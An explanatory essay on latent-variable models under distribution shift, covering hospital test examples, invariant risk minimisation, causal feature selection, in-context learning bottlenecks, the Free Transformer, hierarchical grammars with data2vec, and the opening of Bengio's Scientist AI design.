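A learner that has identified the illness behind a clinic's records still has to make predictions in conditions the records don't cover. How much knowing the illness helps depends on what has changed.

| Change | Example | What a correct latent model still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden cause becomes more or less common | An outbreak | The new frequency, which unlabelled records can often supply |
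| A mechanism changes | A new strain rarely causes fever | Data on the changed mechanism (the others still apply) |
| Known causes occur in a new combination | A patient has a cold and flu, when earlier patients had only one of them | A rule for how their effects combine |
| A cause takes a value it never had before | An infection is more severe than any on record | A mechanism that keeps the same form beyond the recorded range |

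### When the hidden cause becomes rarer

Suppose a hospital records the result of a quick test (x) and whether the patient later needs oxygen (y). Both depend on an infection (z) that nobody records. The test is positive in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. Of infected patients, 90% need oxygen, compared with 10% of the others.

If half of all patients have the infection, 80% of those who test positive have it. Their chance of needing oxygen is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a network trained to predict oxygen from the test would learn this figure. At a second hospital, only one patient in ten has the infection, so a patient who tests positive there has a 31% chance of being infected and about a 0.35 chance of needing oxygen.

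A model with the right latent variable can work this out without knowing who needed oxygen at the second hospital. It only needs the share of positive tests, because

P(x = 1) = 0.2 + 0.6 P(z = 1)

If 26% of tests are positive, 10% of patients have the infection. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of this estimate is 2.3 percentage points. A much weaker test, positive in 55% of infected patients and 45% of uninfected patients, would give a standard error of 16 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

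The calculation assumes that the test works equally well at both hospitals. Suppose instead that half the patients at the second hospital are infected, as at the first, but its test detects only 32% of infections. Again, 26% of tests would be positive, so the latent model would make the same adjustment and predict 0.35. The right answer would now be 0.59, which is closer to the unadjusted prediction of 0.74 than to 0.35. Adjusting for the wrong kind of change can therefore be worse than not adjusting. A single test can't distinguish the two cases, but several symptoms could, because a change in the mechanism behind one symptom alters how that symptom correlates with the others.

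### Finding the subgroups with a proxy

The first hospital couldn't have built this latent model from the test and oxygen records alone. As with fever and cough earlier, many models fit two yes-or-no variables equally well, and here those models make different predictions for the second hospital.

One such model leaves out the infection and assumes label shift, meaning that the test result depends directly on whether the patient will need oxygen. At the first hospital, the test is positive in 74% of patients who need oxygen and 26% of those who don't, so the model fits perfectly. At the second hospital, where 26% of all tests are positive, the model implies that nobody needs oxygen, although 18% of patients do. The other standard assumption, covariate shift, is that the chance of needing oxygen given the test result never changes, so it still gives 0.74.

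Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, show how extra records from the first hospital can solve this problem. They write u for an unrecorded subgroup, p for probabilities at the old hospital and q for those at the new one:

q(y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x) × q(u)/p(u)

Each subgroup keeps its old prediction, and the last factor changes its weight. For a positive test, infection gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and no infection gets 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. The weights sum to 0.52, so the probability of infection is 0.16/0.52, or 31%, as before.

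To estimate these terms, the old hospital must record two further variables, which the new hospital doesn't need:

- A proxy is a noisy sign of the subgroup that is unrelated to everything else once the subgroup is known. If the subgroups differ in income, the region where a patient lives could serve as a proxy.
- A concept is a summary that carries the whole effect of the inputs on the outcome within each subgroup. A doctor's note about the presence and spread of an infection might qualify.

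The proof compares two tables for patients with the same concept value. The first gives the frequency of each combination of input and proxy, and the second counts only the patients who had the outcome. Each subgroup's contribution to the second table is its contribution to the first, multiplied by its chance of the outcome. If those chances differ between subgroups, linear algebra can separate the subgroups. It doesn't label them, but the formula sums over all of them, so labels aren't needed. The inputs and the proxy each need at least as many values as there are subgroups, and every subgroup at the new hospital must also exist at the old one.

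Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which one subgroup grew from 10% to 90% of the population. They scored each method by how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Old population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.956 | 0.686 |
| Covariate-shift correction | 0.911 | 0.327 |
| Label-shift correction, given the true rates | 0.956 | 0.685 |
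| Latent model without the assumed structure | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| Latent model with the assumed structure | 0.943 | 0.813 |
| Correction using the true subgroups | 0.784 | 0.917 |
| Training on the new population | 0.761 | 0.919 |

Adding a latent variable helped only when the model also had the right relations among the subgroup, proxy, concept and outcome, and even then it closed only about half the gap. The researchers designed the simulation so that ordinary training would fail and their own assumptions would hold. A real hospital couldn't test most of those assumptions, because it has no record of the subgroups. The proxy also has to be fairly good. When it was very noisy, a more direct version of the method did worse than no correction.

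### Searching for a rule that never changes

Another approach is to look for a single rule that works in every environment and needs no adjustment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, searches for a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w that uses it. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

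subject to w being the best possible predictor from Φ in every environment e

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two parks. The background indicates the right animal 90% of the time in one park and 70% in the other, while the shape, partly hidden by fog, does so 85% of the time in both. The best use of the background differs between the parks, so a representation that includes it breaks IRM's condition, while one that includes only the shape satisfies it. If the background were equally reliable in both parks, the condition would not rule it out.

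Two parks may also be too few. Suppose the weather is a second misleading clue, right 70% of the time in the first park and 90% in the second. Each clue's reliability differs between the parks, but the number of clues that point to a cow is equally informative in both. When both clues point to a cow, the animal is a cow 95% of the time in either park, provided the clues are independent for each kind of animal. IRM would keep this count because it satisfies the condition and improves the predictions. In a third park where each clue was right only 10% of the time, an animal would be a cow about 1% of the time when both clues pointed to a cow.

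IRM doesn't solve the hospital problem either, because no rule that predicts the need for oxygen from the test holds at both hospitals, even though every mechanism is the same. Among patients who test positive, the chance of needing oxygen is 0.74 at the first hospital and 0.35 at the second. Among those who test negative, it is 0.26 at the first and 0.12 at the second.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reviews later work on IRM. Elan Rosenfeld and others identified major failure cases, and researchers proposed several extensions in response. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many such methods, including IRM, on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. None consistently beat ordinary training, which just minimises the average loss on the training data. A 2023 comparison on tabular data had a similar result.

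### Causal features against all features

Those comparisons tested algorithms that try to find stable relations automatically. Nastl and Hardt instead chose the causal features by hand, using published research and, for some tasks, advice from a medical practitioner. Their 16 tasks included predicting diabetes, income, voting and deaths in hospital. Each dataset had environments set aside for testing.

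They sorted the features by their relation to the target. For diabetes, education and former smoking were "causal". Obesity was "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", meaning a consequence of diabetes. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features.

The models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new environments, apart from differences within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally fell no further in new environments than that of the models with only causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat standard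 models trained on the arguably causal features.

This is strong evidence against choosing features this way for datasets like these, but weaker evidence about causal knowledge in general. The strict causal sets were often tiny, with five of 7,491 features for deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, the models using these sets did little more than predict the most common answer. The broader sets sometimes included nearly every feature, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis, so they barely differed from the full set.

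Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tests didn't meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. In three of the datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, many features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments, including place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unrecorded causes are affecting the target.

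They also ran a simulation with the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all the features did better, and when s became −1, the model with only x did better.

A simple case shows when a model does better without the non-causal feature. Suppose there is one such feature, r, that a and b are both 1, and that x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A model trained on both features predicts x + r, so its squared error in the new environment is 1 + (1 − s)². A model trained on x alone has an error of 1 + s². The first model is better whenever s is above 0.5, so leaving out r helps only if the non-causal relation loses more than half its strength.

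The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theoretical guarantee that causal features do best in the worst case if the records include all direct causes and the other features can change by any amount. They doubt that real datasets meet these conditions. Machlanski and colleagues agree that records rarely include every cause of the target. They explain Nastl and Hardt's result, but don't provide a real dataset on which causal features do best.

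### How non-causal features can stand in for the hidden cause

The hospital example suggests a reason extra features help. The only cause of needing oxygen there is the infection, which the data doesn't record, so a model restricted to recorded causes has no features to use. The test result is evidence about the infection, even though it doesn't cause patients to need oxygen.

More evidence of this kind makes the ordinary prediction more stable. With one test, a network trained at the first hospital gives probabilities that are off by an average of 20 percentage points at the second. With five independent tests of the same quality, the average error falls to 6 points. When four or five tests agree, they leave little doubt about the infection, so the prediction depends much less on how common the infection is. But three positive tests and two negative ones provide the same evidence as a single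 positive test, and the prediction is again 0.74 when it should be 0.35.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues make this argument in general terms in *When Shifts Happen* (2026). They argue that models using all features do well because the shifts occur in a hidden cause that affects both the inputs and the target. Non-causal features carry information about that cause, so including them makes the relation between inputs and target change less. In one of their comparisons, a plain neural network scored 83.7% in familiar environments and 80.9% in new ones, while IRM scored 67.7% and 65.5%. IRM's accuracy fell slightly less, but it started so much lower that the extra stability had little value.

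Methods that search for unchanging rules also discard information that depends on the environment but is still useful there. In *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) try to keep this information. Their recommender system uses data about a user to infer a probability distribution over an unrecorded environment, then averages its predictions over that distribution, much as the hospital model averages over infected and uninfected patients. They report that it outperformed 13 other methods on all 12 measures across three datasets, beating the strongest by up to 25.6%. Their theory assumes that only the mix of users changes and that no new user has features outside the training range, so it doesn't cover changing mechanisms or values never seen in training.

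### What a few labelled examples add

Most of these methods use no labels from the new environment. A hospital could often collect some, and causal knowledge might then reduce how many it needs. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for linear regression.

One example is a hospital that wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A doctor knows that one symptom looks different in the new population but isn't sure about another. This leaves two candidate models, one that uses only the causes of skin cancer and one that also uses the second symptom. The hospital can train both on its large old dataset and use the labels from the new population only to choose between them.

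The number of labels required depends on how much the candidates' errors differ in the new population. If their average squared errors differ by Δ, Kostin and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled patients, and no method can choose reliably with far fewer. Comparing the candidates on held-out patients may take on the order of 1/Δ². For a difference of 0.01, that is roughly 100 patients compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The old dataset must also be large enough, and the inputs must not have changed too much.

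Causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot, because larger shifts tend to produce larger differences between candidates. After a small shift, the hospital may be unable to tell which candidate is better, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

### New combinations and values never seen

An outbreak changes how common an illness is, but each patient still resembles some earlier ones. Predicting fever is a different problem when a patient has a combination of illnesses that no earlier patient had. In the earlier noisy-OR example, a patient with both a cold and flu has an 88% chance of fever. If only the stronger illness counted, the chance would be 80%, the same as for flu alone. Both rules make the same predictions for patients with one illness, so knowing that a patient has both illnesses doesn't determine the chance of fever.

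In Concept Modulation Models, the framework mentioned earlier, Yi and colleagues work out when data from observed conditions do settle such a question. They use a quantity called the attribute potential, where c is a set of latent values, a is a condition such as a treatment, and a₀ is a baseline such as no treatment:

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

A condition's potential measures how that condition changes the probability of each set of latent values. If two models agree on all the observed conditions, then under suitable assumptions some translation between their latent values makes their potentials match in each of those conditions. Yi and colleagues prove that the models agree on a new condition exactly when the same translation also makes their potentials match there.

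Suppose severity S and dehydration D are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A drug lowers average severity by 1, so its potential is −S − ½. Fluids lower average dehydration by 1, so their potential is −D − ½. If the treatments don't interact, the potential for both together is the sum, −S − D − 1. Any two models in which potentials add must agree on the combination if they agree on untreated patients and on each treatment alone.

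This can work even if the model has the wrong latent variables. The rotated variables a and b from the earlier example, each a mixture of severity and dehydration, fit these data just as well. In that model, the drug changes a by −0.71 and b by +0.71, while fluids change both by −0.71. The combined changes are −1.41 and 0, the same as those produced by lowering severity and dehydration by 1 each. So a model can sometimes predict a new combination without identifying the causes, but it must assume correctly how the effects combine. If the drug stopped patients absorbing the fluids, both models would be wrong, and we couldn't detect this from records of each treatment alone.

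The same difficulty arises when a known cause takes a value that has never been seen. Suppose that each tablet of a drug lowers average severity by 1, and that no patient has taken more than two. A model in which the effect continues in a straight line predicts a fall of 4 for four tablets. Another, in which the effect levels off after two tablets, predicts a fall of 2. Both models have the right cause and give the same predictions for every patient so far. The video models that failed on balls moving at unfamiliar speeds had a similar problem.

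### Causal structure or better features

Some recent robot systems that their designers describe as causal do much better in unfamiliar surroundings. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare their system, CSWAM, with FastWAM, an earlier model that learns to predict both future video and a robot's actions. FastWAM's only visual input is the current view, encoded in a format designed for reconstructing images, so a new tablecloth can change the input even when the objects haven't moved. CSWAM adds features from V-JEPA 2.1, a network already trained on video to predict missing features instead of pixels. It computes these features from eight current and past frames and also learns to predict how they will change.

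The researchers trained both systems on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 two-armed tasks in plain simulated scenes, then tested them in scenes with randomised appearance. They did this with and without earlier training of the video and action parts on 5,000 hours of robot data:

| System | Earlier robot training | Success in plain scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | No | 63.68% | 1.82% |
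| FastWAM | Yes | 76.68% | 10.16% |
| CSWAM | No | 78.48% | 9.36% |
| CSWAM | Yes | 84.46% | 45.18% |

The increase from 10.16% to 45.18% is large, and average success also rose in tests on real robots, from 27.5% to 70.0% across two tasks and three levels of difficulty. But CSWAM is "causal" mainly in the sense that it uses current and past frames and never future ones. It doesn't recover a graph of causes or estimate which mechanisms have changed.

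The results in the table also depend heavily on pretraining. Earlier robot training alone raised FastWAM's success to about the level that CSWAM reached without it. Combining the robot training with the V-JEPA features worked far better than using either alone, which suggests that they complement each other. One would expect this if the system gained features that track objects and their movement while ignoring some of the scenery.

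Further tests by Liu and colleagues don't separate the explanations. Replacing V-JEPA with DINOv3, which processes each image separately, lowered success in randomised scenes from 94.3% to 92.8%. Removing the past frames lowered it to 92.5%. However, these systems had also trained on randomised scenes, so the small differences don't show which component matters when the scenes are new.

*CausalWAM* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two robot models that share the same demonstrations and training procedure. They differ only in a component that selects the parts of the image relevant to the next action and a penalty that encourages it to select few, so a difference in their success can't come from better pretrained features. Such a difference still wouldn't prove that the selected parts are causes, because a small selection can consist of shortcuts. If a mug always stood on a red mat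 in the demonstrations, selecting only the mat could be enough to find the mug. Moving the mat while leaving the mug in place would show whether the robot relied on the mat.

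## Adding latent variables to sequence models

Comparisons between robot systems don't easily separate the effect of causal structure from the effect of better features. A more direct test is to train two transformers that differ mainly in whether they have an explicit latent variable, then give both the same tasks.

### Forcing examples through a bottleneck

In-context learning is a trained transformer's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (−1, −3), followed by the query x = 6. The latent variable is the slope, 3, so the correct answer is 18. A transformer could infer the slope and multiply, or it could average the answers of the examples closest to the query, which would give about 6. Attention, the operation that lets each position in the input collect information from similar positions,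 is well suited to this averaging. Both methods work when the query lies among the examples, but only inferring the slope works when the query is far from them.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers generalise better when they can't compare the query with the examples directly. The ordinary model was an eight-layer transformer in which the query could attend to every example. In the other model, a four-layer transformer summarised the examples in one short vector, and a second network made the prediction from that vector and the query alone. The second network was either another four-layer transformer or a simple feed-forward network. The models had comparable numbers of parameters and were given 16 to 128 examples at a time.

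| Task | Latent variable | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, such as straight lines or sums of sine waves | The slope, or the height of each wave | Queries spread three times as widely |
| Classifying points | The boundary between the classes | Queries spread three times as widely |
| Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle from intelligence tests | The rule behind the pattern | New combinations of familiar parts of rules |
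| Alchemy, a game in which potions change stones | The rules for potions and stones | New combinations of familiar rules |
| Predicting gene activity in cells | The one or two genes that researchers had targeted | New pairs of genes |

In familiar conditions, all the models predicted accurately, and the ordinary one was slightly more accurate than the rest. In new conditions, they did about equally well on classification and the last three tasks. On regression, they all became much less accurate, though the ordinary model's accuracy fell slightly less than the others'. The bottleneck therefore gave no general advantage.

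### Finding the fault

The bottleneck vector might not have contained the latent variable, or the second network might have used it badly. Mittal and colleagues first tried to read the true latent variable from the vector with a linear map. This worked well on most tasks, even though the models hadn't been explicitly trained to encode that variable. They then trained new models with an additional penalty for failing to encode it. This didn't help, apart from a small improvement on Raven's matrices.

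Finally, they replaced the second network with the true formula. For straight lines, a linear map turned the bottleneck vector into a slope, and the model multiplied the slope by the query. This greatly improved predictions in new conditions and solved most of the tasks tested. So the models had usually inferred the right latent variable but had not learned a mechanism that worked outside the training range.

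Multiplication is an example of this. The feed-forward network builds its output from flat pieces, while the product of two inputs is a curved surface. The network can fit the surface closely where it has training data and still be far off elsewhere.

The true formula didn't help when the task was to imitate a small neural network with random weights. The latent variable in that task is the network's full set of weights, and Mittal and colleagues suspect the examples are not enough to infer it. An ordinary transformer can avoid this problem by comparing the query with the examples.

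The bottleneck did make the models easier to interpret. In Alchemy, the researchers replaced the part of the vector that encoded one rule with the corresponding part from a game with a different rule. The predictions usually changed to match the new rule. They couldn't find a part of the ordinary model that worked this way.

The repair has limited practical use because it requires knowing the mechanism in advance. The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch to make one prediction per input, so large pretrained language models may behave differently. For the puzzles, the game and the gene data, the ordinary model already performed well on new combinations, which left little room for improvement.

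### A random choice inside a language model

Language models face a related problem when they generate text. Suppose a model has been trained on film reviews, each either positive or negative. An ordinary transformer generates one token at a time and has no separate variable for whether the review is positive or negative, so it has to infer this from the tokens it has already produced. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) proposes adding random latent variables so that the model can make such choices without inferring them from its own output.

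He illustrates the difference with a hidden coin toss, Z. If Z is 1, each symbol in a sequence is 1 with probability 1 − ε. If Z is 0, each symbol is 1 with probability ε. A model that has Z needs only these two probabilities. Without it, the model must calculate the odds from the number of 1s so far, k, among t symbols:

odds that Z = 1: ((1 − ε)/ε)^(2k − t)

With ε = 0.1, the sequence 1, 1, 0 makes the odds 9 to 1. The next symbol is then 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

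This is the same calculation as for the clinic's symptoms, and a network with a single hidden unit can perform it. Fleuret accepts that a large enough ordinary transformer could learn to write both kinds of review perfectly, but he argues that inferring hidden choices takes extra computation and that a few wrong or ambiguous words can cause errors in the rest of the text. Some latent variables are also harder to infer, such as the position where a pattern will appear.

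The Free Transformer is an ordinary transformer with a random input halfway through its layers. At each position, it draws one of 65,536 values (16 random bits), converts that value into a vector, and adds the vector to the information that the next layer's attention can collect.

During training, an encoder selects random values that fit the text. It reuses the first half of the transformer and adds one layer that can read the whole text, including later words. The loss combines the usual next-token error with a KL term, as in a variational autoencoder. To prevent posterior collapse, Fleuret uses free bits, which exempt a certain amount of information per token from the KL penalty.

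If this allowance is too large, the encoder can copy the text into the latent variable. Fleuret demonstrated this with strings of 64 characters, mostly underscores. Each string contained one letter repeated eight times at a random position, and exclamation marks replaced about one character in 16. The model received the letter in advance.

| Allowance per character | Total for 64 characters | What the latent variable controlled |
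|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | The position of the letters |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | The whole string, with incorrect results |

These results fit the amount of information needed. Specifying one of the 57 possible positions takes 5.8 bits, and the exclamation marks take about 22 bits more. With 8 bits per character, the model could reproduce training strings from the encoder's values. When it generated new strings, the values were random, so the output was often nonsense.

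The same thing happened with real text. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters had an average error of about 2.6 bits per token. An allowance of 4 bits was therefore enough to reveal the next token, and performance on later tests collapsed, which did not happen with an allowance of 2 bits.

### Which benchmarks improved

The extra layer adds about 3.6% to the computing and memory needs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 3.1% for one with 8 billion. In the largest test, Fleuret trained an ordinary and a Free Transformer with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, allowing half a bit per token. Because scores fluctuated during training, he reports both the final scores and the averages over the last third of training. The table shows the five benchmarks he highlights, followed by three of the other 11:

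| Benchmark | Final, ordinary | Final, Free | Average, ordinary | Average, Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8% | 29.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8% | 44.0% | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 29.6% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 59.2% | 62.3% | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
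| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 54.2% | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 47.3% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 46.0% |

On the other 11 benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction. Fleuret used training settings tuned for the ordinary model, which may have limited the Free Transformer's performance.

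Some of the gains are small, however. The final difference on HumanEval+ is five of 164 problems. Earlier runs on 200 billion tokens also gave erratic results. Allowing half a bit per token raised the CommonsenseQA score from 35.6% to 45.0%, but each of the three other allowances produced a lower score than the ordinary model's. Half a bit also lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 70.5% to 63.2%. After these runs, Fleuret chose half a bit for the largest test, which used the same benchmarks.

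It is also unclear whether random choices caused the improvement. The encoder runs on prompts as well as on training texts, so the Free Transformer, unlike an ordinary transformer, can pass some information from the end of a question back to its beginning. This might help with multiple-choice questions. One could test this by using random values for the prompt too. Fleuret suggests that ordinary transformers may have a fundamental weakness outside their training distribution, but these benchmarks don't test a controlled change in conditions.

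Fleuret leaves larger models and datasets to future work. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (March 2026) uses a related design but puts the latent variables in a different place, so it is not a replication. It replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with a block that infers a Gaussian distribution, samples a latent state from it and turns the sample into the layer's output. Each latent state is local to one block.

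### A grammar with several hidden levels

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true latent variables, which makes it hard to measure how much data a model needs to find them. The random hierarchy model, introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), is an artificial grammar that avoids this problem. It starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with a short group of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those in the same way, and continues until it reaches visible tokens. Four numbers describe the grammar:

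- L is the number of times the symbols are expanded.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level.
- s is the number of symbols in each group.
- m is the number of different groups that can replace a given symbol.

The rules are random, but no group can come from two different symbols. Groups that come from the same symbol are synonyms, since swapping them changes nothing higher up.

With L = 4, v = 10, s = 3 and m = 10, a grammar has 400 rules. Each 81-token string starts from one of ten symbols and results from 40 replacements with ten options each, so there are 10⁴¹ possible strings, too many to store as special cases. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) points out that tables of recent tokens, like those for the even process, have a similar problem.

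A learner can discover the hidden symbols because synonyms appear in the same contexts. Here is a small grammar with the letters x, y and z and the hidden symbols A, B and C. Each string has two pairs of letters, and the hidden symbols behind the pairs can be AB, AC, BA, BB, CA or CC, all equally often. The table shows how likely each letter is to come third:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Then x | Then y | Then z |
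|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| yy or xz | B | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| zz or yx | C | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Someone who knows nothing about A, B and C can count which letters follow each pair, then group the pairs with matching frequencies. With 60 strings, each pair comes first in only about ten, so a frequency of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which is too large to group the pairs reliably. With 6,000 strings, the standard error is 1.6 points and the groups are clear.

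The same comparison of signal and noise gives the general formula. There are vm possible groups, so in P strings each occurs about P/(vm) times at a given place, and the estimated frequencies are off by roughly √(vm/P). The true frequencies for two different hidden symbols differ by roughly 1/m, so the noise is smaller than this difference once P exceeds about vm³.

### Why higher levels need more data

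Higher levels of the tree are harder to learn from tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues show that the correlation between two symbols shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree. Each additional rule between a group and the token it helps predict multiplies the data needed by about m. Recovering every hidden level below the top by predicting tokens therefore takes about vm^(L+1) strings.

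A network can also learn the grammar from strings labelled with their top symbol. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* finds that deep networks need about n_c × m^L labelled strings, where n_c is the number of classes, and that they start to treat synonyms alike at about that number. Shallow networks need far more data as the strings get longer.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) shows how to avoid this growth. Once a learner has grouped the lowest level, it can replace each group with a label and treat the labels as a new string. In the small grammar, xyxz becomes AB. Predicting one label from another is as easy as predicting tokens was at the level below, so every level needs only about vm³ strings, and the learner can reuse the same strings at each level.

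For v = 10, s = 3, m = 10 and ten classes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Levels (L) | Tokens per string | Strings needed with class labels | Strings needed predicting tokens | Strings needed predicting own latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 100 million | 1 billion | 10,000 |

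Korchinski and colleagues prove the last formula for an algorithm that groups one level at a time. They assume that all groups are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have sufficiently different contexts, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. Some combinations of symbols must also be impossible, because if every combination were allowed, all strings would be equally likely and there would be no correlations to learn from. Even when the method works, it can't determine which of the highest groups share a top symbol, so this last step needs labels.

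### Networks that predict their own latents

The researchers first tested the clustering algorithm. With five levels, the number of strings it needed grew as m to the power 3.1, close to the predicted 3. They then built a stack of small neural networks, each with a part that predicts neighbouring symbols and a part that gives similar predictions the same label. With four levels, the exponent for the stack's data requirement was 2.9. The amount of data the stack needed didn't change noticeably between three and seven levels.

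They also tested data2vec, an existing method with no separate networks for different levels. It trains two copies of a transformer, a "student" and a "teacher". The student receives a string with some tokens masked, while the teacher receives the complete string. The student learns to predict the teacher's activations, averaged over several layers, at the masked positions. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

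At first, the teacher's activations contain little more information than the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden symbols. As the teacher's weights catch up with the student's, its activations start to encode those symbols too, and the student can use them to learn the next level. With four levels, the exponent for data2vec was 2.8. A transformer of the same size trained to predict masked tokens followed the much steeper formula for tokens, with an exponent of about 5.

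The researchers also replaced groups of tokens with synonyms. With more training data, these swaps changed data2vec's activations less than swaps to unrelated strings did, which is good evidence that it had grouped the synonyms. In the main comparison with token prediction, each training step used new strings, so the number of strings also reflects how quickly each method trains. Only the exponents are therefore comparable between the two methods. Data2vec followed the same formula when the researchers reused a fixed set of strings.

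They conclude that explicitly stacking such networks, as Yann LeCun and others have proposed, may be largely unnecessary. They mention two recent image and video methods that predict several levels at once, with excellent reported results. One is V-JEPA 2.1, whose features the CSWAM robot system used. These methods aren't simple stacks, and the theory doesn't yet cover them.

Real language is much less regular than this grammar, because its sentences vary in structure, its rules can apply to their own output, and the same words can have several meanings. In the artificial grammar, the visible tokens determine every hidden symbol below the top, whereas a patient's symptoms don't determine whether the patient is ill. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned a hierarchical rule when a simpler rule also fitted the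 training data.

### Three kinds of latent variable

The term "latent" means something different in each of these experiments:

| | Bottleneck model | Free Transformer | data2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the latent represents | The task shared by a set of examples | A choice that affects the text | Features of the input, such as hidden symbols |
| Where its value comes from | A network computes it from the examples | The encoder infers it in training, and the model draws it at random when writing | The teacher computes it from the complete input |
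| Does the model represent uncertainty about it? | Not explicitly | Yes, as a distribution over values | Not explicitly |
| What the experiment measured | Accuracy in new conditions | Benchmark scores | The number of training strings needed |

Only the Free Transformer has a latent variable like that of a variational autoencoder, with a prior and an approximate posterior. The bottleneck model makes a single estimate, and data2vec uses its own activations as targets.

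The different results are therefore compatible. Mittal and colleagues generated new training data throughout most of their experiments, so their comparison could not show whether a bottleneck reduces the amount of data needed. Korchinski and colleagues measured this, but they tested their networks on strings from the grammar used in training, not in new conditions. A transformer that predicts tokens can also learn the hidden symbols if it is trained on enough strings.

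Korchinski and colleagues suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on training sets of different sizes, using the same network design. They expect a large difference when there is little data and similar representations when there is a lot. If the comparison also changed how often each rule applies, it could test whether the hidden symbols that data2vec learns from fewer examples remain useful in new conditions.

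## Using statements about the world as latent variables

In a design called Scientist AI, each latent variable is a sentence, such as "compound C is toxic to fish", and the system estimates the probability that the sentence is true. Data2vec's latents are unnamed patterns of activation, so nobody can ask the network about one of them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* in June and revised it in July. The work comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

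A language model trained to continue human text learns to reproduce what people write, including their mistakes, lies and goals. To make AI safer, Bengio and colleagues want a system that explains the text by what is true in the world, so that people can ask it about the world and not just about what somebody would say. This depends on whether the latent variable called "C is toxic to fish" comes to represent whether C is toxic to fish.

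### From text to latent statements

The design first turns all training text into statements that are certainly true. A web page's claim that C is toxic becomes "Source S asserted that C is toxic", with the date and place of publication. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are entered as plain facts. The data don't show whether an ordinary claim is true, so its truth is a latent variable.

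Two components then work together. The Explainer, a trained generative model, proposes a few latent statements that might explain a record, such as "S works for a rival manufacturer". If the record contains a claim X, the Explainer must also propose X itself. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and how probable the record is if the statements are true. With X as the only latent statement:

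P(S asserts X) = P(X) × P(S asserts X | X) + P(not X) × P(S asserts X | not X)

Suppose the Predictor gives X a probability of 50%, and S would assert X with probability 90% if it were true and 20% if it were false. The record of S asserting X then has a probability of 55%. Raising the probability of X to 60% raises the record's probability to 62%. Training that makes the record more probable can therefore change the Predictor's estimate for X, even though no example has a label for whether X is true.

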